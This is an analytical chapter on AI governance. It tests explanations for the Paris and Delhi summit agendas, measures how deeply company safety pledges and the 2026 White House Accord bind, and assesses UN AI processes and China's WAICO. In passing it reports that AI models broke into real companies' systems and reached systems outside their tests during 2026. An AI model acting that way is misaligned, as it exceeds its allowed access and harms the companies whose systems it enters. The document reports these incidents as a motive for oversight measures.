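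The evidence on membership is mixed. Bouverot said in July that people in many countries were asking for help with computing power, data and training, and called this "a very loud and clear message". But France decided whom to invite and which countries would lead the working groups. According to Euronews (2025), Brazil and Morocco led the group on public-interest AI, while Britain and South Korea, the hosts of the first two summits, led the one on trust. A host that wants to talk about access will invite countries that want access, so the guest list may be as much a result of the agenda as a cause of it. Public opinion can't have set the tracks either, because the consultation that *AI and Democracy* announced opened on 18 September, months after the working groups had started.

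The explanation based on French industrial interests passes a harder test. At the same hearing, Bouverot said the summit had a clear economic objective, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Her statement proves little on its own, because any organiser would tell parliament that a summit was good for business. The commission's report is stronger evidence, because it gave a motive for abandoning the frontier-risk framing months before the agenda appeared, and one of the commission's leaders then prepared the summit. Even the environmental theme suited France, since Bouverot told the deputies that the country's low-carbon electricity was an advantage for training models.

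French interests cannot explain the broader agenda at Seoul, though, which South Korea and Britain had set while Biden was still backing work on safety. Pouget notes that many countries fear missing out on AI's benefits more than anything else, which suggests that few governments would have fought to keep frontier risk at the centre. But Pouget also finds that expert and public opinion favoured caution, so weak support from governments does not necessarily mean that people considered the danger imaginary.

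The most likely account of the agenda therefore combines two of the five explanations. France had its own reasons to change the subject, and too few governments cared enough to stop it. The summit series had hardly any rules, which made the change easy. A month before Paris, Dennis and colleagues were still asking for an agreed scope and a clear method of choosing hosts. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo written before the summit, warned that the series' focus could drift. An institutionalist would expect the chair to set the direction of an institution with so few rules.

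The order of events counts against hegemonic stability theory. If the frontier-risk agenda had depended on American support, it should have weakened after that support ended, but France changed the agenda at least six months before then.

### Agenda, text and signatures

The Paris summit's agenda, its statement and the signatures on that statement came from different decisions, made at different times and partly by different people. The usual mistake in explaining why the summit "turned away from safety" is to treat them as one outcome with one cause.

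EU governments had unanimously endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), so Vance's speech on 11 February came too late to influence the wording. American negotiators might have influenced it earlier in the winter, and the drafts would show whether they did.

| Explanation | Agenda, probably settled by September 2024 | Text, settled by 6 February 2025 | Signatures, 11 February 2025 |
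|---|---|---|---|
| New American administration | Too late | Possible, through negotiation | Likely for the United States, possible for Britain |
| French industrial interests | Likely | Likely, for example on market concentration | Little bearing |
| Broader membership | Partly, but France chose the guests | Likely, on digital divides | May explain why so many states signed |
| Competition after DeepSeek | Too late | Little time to matter | Possible for the United States |
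| Weak support for the frontier-risk framing | Likely | Likely, since the warning disappeared | Fits badly with Britain's stated reason |

Treating the early choice of agenda and the American refusal to sign as a single outcome can make fairly strong evidence look weak. Suppose the choice of agenda had a probability of 0.7 if French interests were the main cause and 0.15 if the American change was. This favours French interests by 4.7 to 1. Suppose the refusal to sign had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 under the same two explanations, which favours the American change by 2.7 to 1. A researcher who multiplies the two ratios gets 1.75 to 1 in favour of French interests and reports that the evidence is weak, when it is fairly strong on both questions and supports a different answer to each. Multiplying likelihood ratios makes sense only when all the observations bear on the same claim.

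### The Delhi summit

The five explanations came from studying the Paris summit, so they need to be tested on another one. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, when Trump was still in office but a different government set the agenda.

| Explanation | Prediction for Delhi | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New American administration | Frontier risk stays marginal, and the United States again declines to sign | Right on the agenda, wrong on the signature |
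| French industrial interests | Frontier risk returns once France no longer sets the agenda | Wrong |
| Broader membership | Access and development become more prominent | Right |
| Competition after DeepSeek | The United States and China do not endorse the same text | Wrong |
| Weak support for the frontier-risk framing | Frontier risk stays marginal whoever hosts | Right |

India named the event the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. According to the Indian government, more than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, Britain and China.

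The most informative result from Delhi is that the United States signed the declaration. The same administration had refused to sign in Paris, and Delhi was no closer to Bletchley's agenda than Paris had been. A hostile president therefore can't alone explain the refusal. Perhaps India wrote a declaration that Washington found harmless, or Washington wanted good relations with the host. Comparing the two declarations line by line, especially on sustainability and global governance, would help test these explanations.

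The French explanation fails only if it is limited to France. A broader version, in which every host promotes the agenda that suits its own economy, fits the Delhi summit, because India has much to gain from wider use of AI. But that fit doesn't count as evidence for the broader version, because the result was already known. The Delhi summit also can't show whether the host's interests, broad membership or weak support for the frontier-risk framing mattered most, since all three favored the same outcome.

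The Delhi summit is also less independent of the Paris summit than it looks, because India co-chaired the Paris summit and Singh, an Indian official, co-chaired its working group on governance.

### The Manchester Compact

The next test is Britain's proposal for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek the compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, which is much closer to the focus of the Bletchley summit than to that of the Paris or Delhi summits.

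Britain's G20 presidency can help show whether the host's interests or the membership matters more in shaping the agenda, which the Delhi summit could not. The G20's membership is mostly fixed and includes India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so Britain cannot choose participants as freely as France could. If the host's interests matter more, human control should stay central to the agenda. If membership matters more, the text should shift towards access and development during negotiations, regardless of Britain's first draft.

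American influence may be harder to see at the G20 than it was in Paris. The G20 normally adopts its texts by consensus, so an American objection would probably lead to weaker wording rather than a missing signature, and a researcher who looked only at who endorsed the compact would miss that influence.

If frontier risk returns, that will not show that governments cared about it all along, because incidents since Paris may have changed their minds. In 2026, for example, models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Britain's first draft and the date of each later change to it will be the most useful evidence of which explanation is right.

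## Company safety pledges and what keeping them shows

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris, and most of them eventually did. That counts as cooperation only if they would not have published the plans anyway. Treaty scholars have argued over the same problem since the 1990s, because states seem to keep most of their agreements, but it is unclear how much the agreements affect what states do.

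### Compliance and depth

Compliance means doing what was promised, however little that was. Depth is how far an agreement moves behaviour from what the parties would have done without it.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, start from the view that states tend to keep their agreements. They call this an assumption because nobody can measure compliance in general. For example, there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend the assumption on the grounds that states join treaties by consent and negotiate terms that suit them. Officials also lack the time to reassess the pros and cons of every rule, so they follow rules by default. The paper argues that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to carry it out, or conditions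 have changed since it signed. The paper therefore recommends clearer rules, practical help and openness, and treats punishment as mostly irrelevant.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute what it proves. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether a 75% cut in rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She hears few mistakes at their concerts and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, overlooking that the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

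Downs and colleagues add a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, and beyond about 37% even the threat of permanent suspension would not deter cheating. Deep agreements therefore need more enforcement than shallow ones, and a good record of keeping shallow ones is no evidence that deep ones would hold.

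Chayes and Chayes's explanations for breaches have also had mixed success. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European air pollution agreement, had a clear text and gave its parties enough time to comply, and states with more political capacity complied no better than others. A treaty can also fail when everyone complies. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the whaling convention, whose members kept within their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

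A further problem is that treaties may screen states instead of constraining them, as the political scientist Jana von Stein argued in 2005. Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept its rule against restricting payments for trade tend to keep it. But most of them were already willing and able to do so, and when von Stein allowed for this, much of the rule's apparent effect disappeared. This can happen even with a demanding agreement, if only parties that already meet its demands sign it.

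### What changes when the parties are companies

Unlike a state, a company has a government above it that can turn a voluntary promise into law, as California has done with safety frameworks. A company may therefore keep its promise to avoid stricter rules. Treaties between states lack this kind of enforcement, but it works only while companies believe they might be regulated.

Companies that can afford any safety team they need have a weaker case for blaming a broken pledge on incapacity. They can still lack knowledge, since nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks. Ambiguous wording matters at least as much in company pledges as in treaties, because companies usually interpret their own promises.

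Retaliation works less well between AI companies than between trading countries. When a country raises tariffs on a partner that cheated, it hurts that partner. But if one AI company drops its safety tests and a competitor responds by dropping its own, the first company loses nothing and the public bears the risk from both.

Companies hold most of the evidence on whether they keep their pledges, and they decide what to publish. Governments also choose which companies to invite, so there is some screening before any company signs.

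### The 2023 White House commitments

Biden's White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies made them that September, and Apple did in July 2024. The commitments cover subjects such as red-teaming, the security of unreleased models, labels for AI-generated content and public reporting. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

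In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They assessed each of the 16 companies using only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

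The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and eleven scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that protects its weights well has good reason not to explain how, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies may therefore have complied more fully than their scores indicate.

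Some high scores required no extra effort. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies made no such models and so passed automatically. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they needed to do anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through their 2024 testing agreements with the American safety institute. That institute did not exist when they made the promise, so the agreements were new behaviour, but the institute's creation may have caused them more than the promise did.

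The results also fit von Stein's argument. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better.

### Measuring depth with a baseline

Suppose a company scores 80% just before it signs a pledge and 83% afterwards. Its compliance is high, but the pledge has a depth of only three points. A second company goes from 20% to 50%. Its final score is below the real average of 53%, but it improved ten times as much as the first. Ranking the two by final score would put them in the wrong order for judging what pledges achieve.

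With 30 indicators, a three-point change amounts to one indicator, such as 25 instead of 24. Two careful scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the real scores, so a change that small might come from the scoring alone.

The depth is also three points only if the company's score would have stayed the same without the pledge. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines, the situation at signing and the trend before it. If the invented company was already improving and would have reached 82% without the pledge, the depth is one point. If it was about to dismantle its safety team and would have fallen to 60%, the depth is 23 points, even though its score rose only three, because most of the pledge's effect was to prevent a decline.

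Wang and colleagues have no scores from before July 2023, so their results cannot show depth, meaning how much the pledges changed what companies did. They recommend that companies report on each commitment after, for example, six months, partly to make clear whether it led them to change course.

A researcher could still build the baseline from archived company websites and papers. Scoring the same 30 indicators at three dates before July 2023 would give a trend as well as a starting point. The scorers should not know whether a document predates the pledge. They should also record when a practice began rather than when the company first described it. Otherwise a company that had red-teamed its models for years but wrote about it only after signing would appear to have improved.

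Companies that did not sign can help estimate how much signatories would have changed without the pledge. If signatories gained 12 points while similar companies outside the pledge gained 8, the estimated depth would be 4 points. Good comparisons are scarce, though. Apple did not sign until July 2024, but it is one unusual company, and the companies that signed in September 2023 had been outside the pledge for only two months. Outsiders may also have copied the signatories, which would make the comparison understate the pledge's effect.

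### The Seoul pledges

The Seoul pledges are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published frameworks among the twenty companies that had signed by December 2025, four of which joined after the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares what the twelve contain. For the original sixteen signatories alone, the two documents give these totals:

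| What the company had done by December 2025 | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | 10 |
| Included conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Included conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |

The last row matters because *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) includes a promise about intolerable risks that covers both. Of the six companies without a framework for severe risks, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

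Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, which provides a rough baseline: the pledge can have produced at most seven of the ten frameworks. But Google DeepMind's was only days old, and the company may have written it with the summit in mind. Meta published its framework shortly before the Paris deadline, which suggests that the pledge affected at least the timing.

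Signing the Seoul pledge has made no visible difference among Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework two years after promising one. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, had none either.

Most of the frameworks are thin. On 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the twelve frameworks score between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. Most companies fall far short of what their competitors already do, and the fact that the science of AI risk is young can't explain that gap.

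Several frameworks also contain escape clauses. Meta's framework limits some security measures to what is "commercially practicable". According to Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Frameworks written since late 2025 are poor evidence about the pledge, because the law now covers much of what companies pledged. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to define risk tiers.

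### The retreat from promises to pause

The most demanding of these promises was that companies would pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did.

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts assign the grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+. The grades can be disputed because the institute campaigns for stricter rules and the experts use their own judgement. The finding on pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework.

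A company can weaken its pledge without breaking the Seoul commitments, under which its approach "may evolve" as long as it explains the change in public. Companies also set their own risk thresholds, so a company can raise a threshold, publish its reasons and release the model while still complying. A researcher who checks only for compliance will miss the decline in the pledge's depth.

This pattern fits the argument of Downs and colleagues well. Publishing a document is easy, and most companies did it. Pausing could make a company lose its place in the market, and no one would punish it for carrying on. The leading companies backed away from the promise to pause. Chayes and Chayes could answer that conditions had changed, since a promise to pause alone makes less sense once several competitors are close behind.

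The dates of the revisions could help show whether companies weakened their pledges because of competition or had only ever meant to keep them while doing so required no sacrifice. If competition was the cause, each revision should follow an advance by a competitor. Under the second explanation, revisions should come when a company's own tests showed a model approaching the limit set in its pledge. Internal drafts would be better evidence, because both events can happen in the same month in a fast-moving industry.

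Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause if other leading developers joined. This condition resembles relative-gains realism applied to companies, but it is weak evidence for the theory. A company that paused alone would lose customers and revenue, which is enough reason to refuse to do so even if it did not care about its rank.

### The White House Accord as a live test

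On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack into other systems, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

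*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the Accord's wording on hacking to incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached systems outside their tests. The Accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

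One improvement on 2023 is that a White House task force is following up with the companies. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. It has since agreed deadlines with the companies, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five. SpaceX replaces xAI, which it owns, in the new list of companies. The last two columns of the table set out what would count as shallow and deep compliance, so that the criteria are fixed before the deadlines pass.

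| Deadline | Promise | Shallow compliance | Deep compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company names a team it already had | A new or larger team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor reads documents and reports in private | The auditor tests unreleased models and publishes the main faults |
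| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | The roadmap collects earlier announcements | It adds dated measures that cost money or time |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards describe current practice | Some current practice fails them, and the company changes it |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | The committee hears a presentation | The committee orders a change that managers had not proposed |

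Every company could meet all five deadlines superficially. The commitment on auditors is especially easy to satisfy because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The same action can be shallow at one company and deep at another, depending on what each already does. The Future of Life Institute provides a baseline from June 2026 for every signatory except Nvidia, which it did not grade. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so creating one would be a real change there but not at Anthropic. Anthropic's framework already included commitments to third-party audits, whereas the institute was still urging Google DeepMind and Meta to set up independent audits or similar mechanisms. Appointing an outside auditor would therefore be stronger evidence of depth at Google and Meta than at Anthropic.

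June is an imperfect baseline, however, because the hacking incidents came to light over the summer and companies would probably have tightened their controls afterwards even without an accord. Microsoft and Amazon are a useful comparison, since both develop frontier models and neither signed. If they also hire auditors and set up board committees by the end of January, the Accord probably did little, unless they were copying the signatories.

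Government testing is another unknown in the baseline. Under Trump's June order, companies can show the government their models before release, but the rules for these reviews are confidential. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the rules. Unless they are public, outsiders can't tell how much of an auditor's work would repeat the government's.

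Both sides of the treaty debate would expect most companies to meet the deadlines, so meeting them is weak evidence for either side. The sides disagree about whether companies will keep promises that lose them money. One test is whether, by the end of 2027, an auditor's finding leads a signatory to delay or restrict a model it had planned to release. A reasonable guess is that the probability of this is 0.1 if the Accord is shallow and 0.4 if it is deep, so a clear case would favour depth by four to one. If no case becomes public, the evidence favours shallowness by only 1.5 to one (0.9 divided by 0.6), partly because a company might delay a model without telling anyone why.

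Researchers who want to run this test should record each company's teams, auditors and board committees before 31 December. After that, much of the evidence of the companies' earlier practices will come from announcements of changes to them.

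## United Nations processes as tests of universalist and Global South theories

Every state can take part in United Nations talks on AI, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. Universalist theory holds that this inclusiveness makes rules more acceptable and, in time, more effective. Since 2024 the Assembly has passed two general resolutions on AI, adopted a digital compact, set up a scientific panel and started an annual dialogue. Nearly all states have accepted these measures, which so far impose almost no obligations on them. The record is therefore much better evidence of whether states accept inclusive processes than of whether those processes influence them.

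### What the theories predict

| | Universalist theory | Global South theories | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Nearly all states, including the leaders in AI | Poorer states press hardest, and powerful ones are wary | Nearly all states, because attending is cheap |
| Agenda | Problems that all states share | Access to AI, capacity-building and a voice | Any subject, provided the text limits nobody powerful |
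| Binding decisions | Move towards the universal forum | Stay in small groups of powerful states | Stay with national governments |
| Later effect | States change policy to fit what they agreed | Poorer states get what richer ones choose to give | None on powerful states |

In this section, realism means the general view that powerful states accept no limits they dislike. Relative-gains realism is less relevant because the UN has not offered the United States and China a deal whose gains they could compare.

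High attendance at a UN meeting doesn't help a researcher choose between universalist and realist theories, because universalists and realists both expect it. The meeting's agenda is better evidence for or against Global South theories. The best evidence for universalist theory would be a government that changed its policy because of something the UN had agreed, but such changes take time.

### From two resolutions to a panel

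| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, led by the United States, on safe and trustworthy AI | None |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, led by China, on capacity-building | None |
| 22 September 2024 | Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex | None on the text |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, on the scientific panel and the dialogue | None |
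| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |

General Assembly resolutions like these are recommendations and create no legal duties for states. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the American resolution and more than 140 the Chinese one, and the United States and China each supported the other's text. The United States did so even though the Chinese resolution called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, an obvious criticism of American chip controls. Six months later, the United States published the diffusion rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world.

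The Assembly adopted the Pact, including the Compact, without a vote, but only after a dispute over a late Russian amendment. The amendment opposed UN interference in states' domestic affairs, and the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it.

The Compact promised a panel and a dialogue but left their design to negotiations in New York, which lasted from January to August 2025. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the June draft added an explicit statement that the resolution did not cover military AI. Both 2024 resolutions already had the same limit, so the addition was probably not a late concession. The Assembly deals with military AI separately, often by vote. In December 2024, for example, 166 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against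 it.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the two bodies little power. The panel produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue lasts up to two days a year, and the first one could produce only a summary by its two chairs. Staff support must come from existing UN resources, and any extra money from voluntary contributions. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact in September 2027.

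The panel's membership rules are more demanding. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

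### What consensus shows, and what the vote added

Adopting a text by consensus means no state asked for a vote. A government may keep quiet because it likes the text, doesn't care, or expects to lose. Spain, which had co-led the negotiations with Costa Rica, took the consensus on resolution 79/325 as a sign of "broad support" (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025)).

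The United States stayed silent on the AI resolution that day, probably because it found the resolution tolerable. It was willing to stand alone on another matter at the same meeting. It demanded a vote on a routine resolution about the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But it was hardly a supporter of the AI resolution. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States spoke out at a Security Council debate on 24 September, four weeks after the consensus and the day before the dialogue's formal launch.

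In February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on the list of panel members. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China (Inquirer).

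The 117 votes for the AI panel support universalist theory less strongly than they appear to, because a routine resolution on the Commonwealth of Independent States won 114. A large majority at the UN doesn't by itself show that states care much about a subject, and 72 states did not vote on the panel at all. Ukraine, one of the two states that abstained, objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated, but it supported the panel and had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it. It would therefore be wrong to code Ukraine's abstention as doubt about UN governance of AI.

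Nearly every state accepted the forum's authority, as universalist theory predicted. The one important opponent was the United States, whose rejection matters more than a count of states suggests because it has most of the world's leading AI supercomputing power and therefore the most to regulate.

### What governments asked for before Geneva

The organisers of the first dialogue held consultations between January and June 2026. In the more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments ranked capacity-building first. This is the clearest support for Global South theories in the UN record, but its significance is easy to overstate.

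The form asked respondents to select "at most 4 options" from the themes in resolution 79/325, not to rank them, as the OECD's submission (2026) shows. A government could tick both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so. If 80% ticked the first and 75% the second, capacity-building would come first by only five points. The result shows which themes governments wanted included, but not whether they would give up safety for capacity-building.

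The published result also combines the responses of all governments. Global South theories are about poorer states, so the ranking supports them only if it reflects the choices of those states. The UN has put the submissions online, so a researcher could sort the governments by income and count again. If rich governments also ticked capacity-building most often, perhaps because it is uncontroversial, the finding would lose most of its value as evidence for these theories.

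Governments also do not speak for everyone in their countries. The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, wanted the dialogue to define "AI red lines", meaning uses that nobody should permit (Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)). A joint submission by a research centre in Delhi and a digital rights network asked for dedicated money for capacity-building, but also for concrete commitments and ways to hold governments and companies to them (CCG and GNI (2026)). The technology industry's trade association CCIA (2026) had a different priority, which was for companies to take part "on equal footing with governments".

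### The Geneva dialogue

The dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026 was open to all 193 member states. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the chairs' summary lists delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives higher figures of nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 people. By either count, attendance was far broader than at Bletchley or Paris.

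The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation. This was a low rank for the leading AI power at a meeting with 60 ministers, but the European Union, which strongly supports the process, also had an official deliver its statement. The delegate's rank is therefore weaker evidence of American reluctance than the February vote.

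According to EJIL: Talk!, access to AI technology was the recurring theme of the statements and the one on which the dialogue could deliver some commitments. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights, but the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not. Uruguay belongs to that group, so a bloc's statement is not a reliable guide to what each member wants. The United States and China promoted their own approaches. The United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and China presented its cheap, open models as a public good (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

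Global South theories fit this agenda well, but access was not its only subject. Safety had its own session, and child protection stood out among the themes in the chairs' summary. The evidence better supports the theories' claim that binding decisions are made elsewhere. The Commerce Department controls chips and briefly controlled models, Washington and Beijing set up their incident channel between themselves, and decisions made in Geneva affect neither the controls nor the channel. Realism also predicts this, so this evidence does not favor one theory over the other. Of the two, only Global South theories explain why access was the recurring theme.

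Developing countries had less success in securing resources for the agenda. After the 2025 resolution passed, the Group of 77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but still insisted on robust capacity-building, for which the resolution contains no fund.

The dialogue met the resolution's requirement, which was only for a summary. The chairs published one on 8 September, an 18-page document that states did not negotiate. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had suggested in January 2026 that the process aim for a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", and the dialogue fell short of that.

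### Who joined the Chinese-led organisation

If states prefer universal forums, they should be reluctant to join rival ones. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva dialogue ended.

| Region | Original signatories | Signed by the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
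| Africa | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal, Zambia, Cameroon, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Lesotho | Tanzania, Togo, Sudan |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The regional grouping follows SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that few African states had joined, but about a third of the signatories were African. They also said, correctly, that no Western country had joined. The signatories include close partners of Beijing and large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria or Mexico. More than 90 of the Group of 77's 134 members have not signed.

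WAICO is not part of the UN, although some news reports say it is. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Supporting the UN is one of its declared priorities, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

Calling WAICO a club is also questionable, since any state may join. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI governance bodies and texts before the signing. They scored each by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN panel and dialogue 0, and the Council of Europe convention −1.5. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the only established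 organisation to combine open membership with a development agenda, and interpret it as an attempt to contest the existing bodies' rules. But their coding relies on China's promises. It gives WAICO the maximum score of 1 for breadth of membership, although 38 of 193 states is about 0.2.

States could join WAICO without leaving other groups. Kenya also belongs to the international network of safety institutes. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, in late June and sent a deputy prime minister to sign the WAICO agreement three weeks later. This fits the argument in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) that states are managing their dependencies rather than choosing sides. Because no state had to give up the UN for WAICO or the reverse, the signatures are little evidence of which one states prefer.

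Washington may force countries to choose between the two camps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that in August it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries they could not belong to both. If Kazakhstan then left one of the two, its decision would reveal much more than either signature did.

### Money, access or influence

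The public evidence on motives is thin, and the best of it concerns Indonesia. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, said Indonesia signed to promote economic development (ANTARA). An analysis by the state news agency, ANTARA (2026), put more weight on influence, arguing that a founding member could help write the rules. It also quoted a scholar who saw the move as part of Indonesia's tradition of dealing with several great powers at once. Neither explanation mentions a payment, although governments tend to give respectable reasons for their decisions.

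Little money seems to have been on offer. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). Even if WAICO's other 37 signatories took all of them, each would get about 27 places a year, enough to help a small ministry but not to build a national AI industry.

Access is a more plausible motive. The agreement's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, and China was offering training before the organisation existed. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported on a workshop in Shanghai in October 2025 for officials from countries including Indonesia, Pakistan, Egypt, Zambia, Brazil and Kazakhstan. All six except Egypt later signed the agreement. The training may have persuaded them to sign, or China may have invited governments that were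 already friendly.

The workshop may also show UN influence, since China presented it as a way to carry out its 2024 resolution. But China wrote that resolution and had its own capacity-building initiative, so it would probably have held the workshop anyway. A UN text has influence in the universalist sense only if it changes the policy of a government that had not been planning the change.

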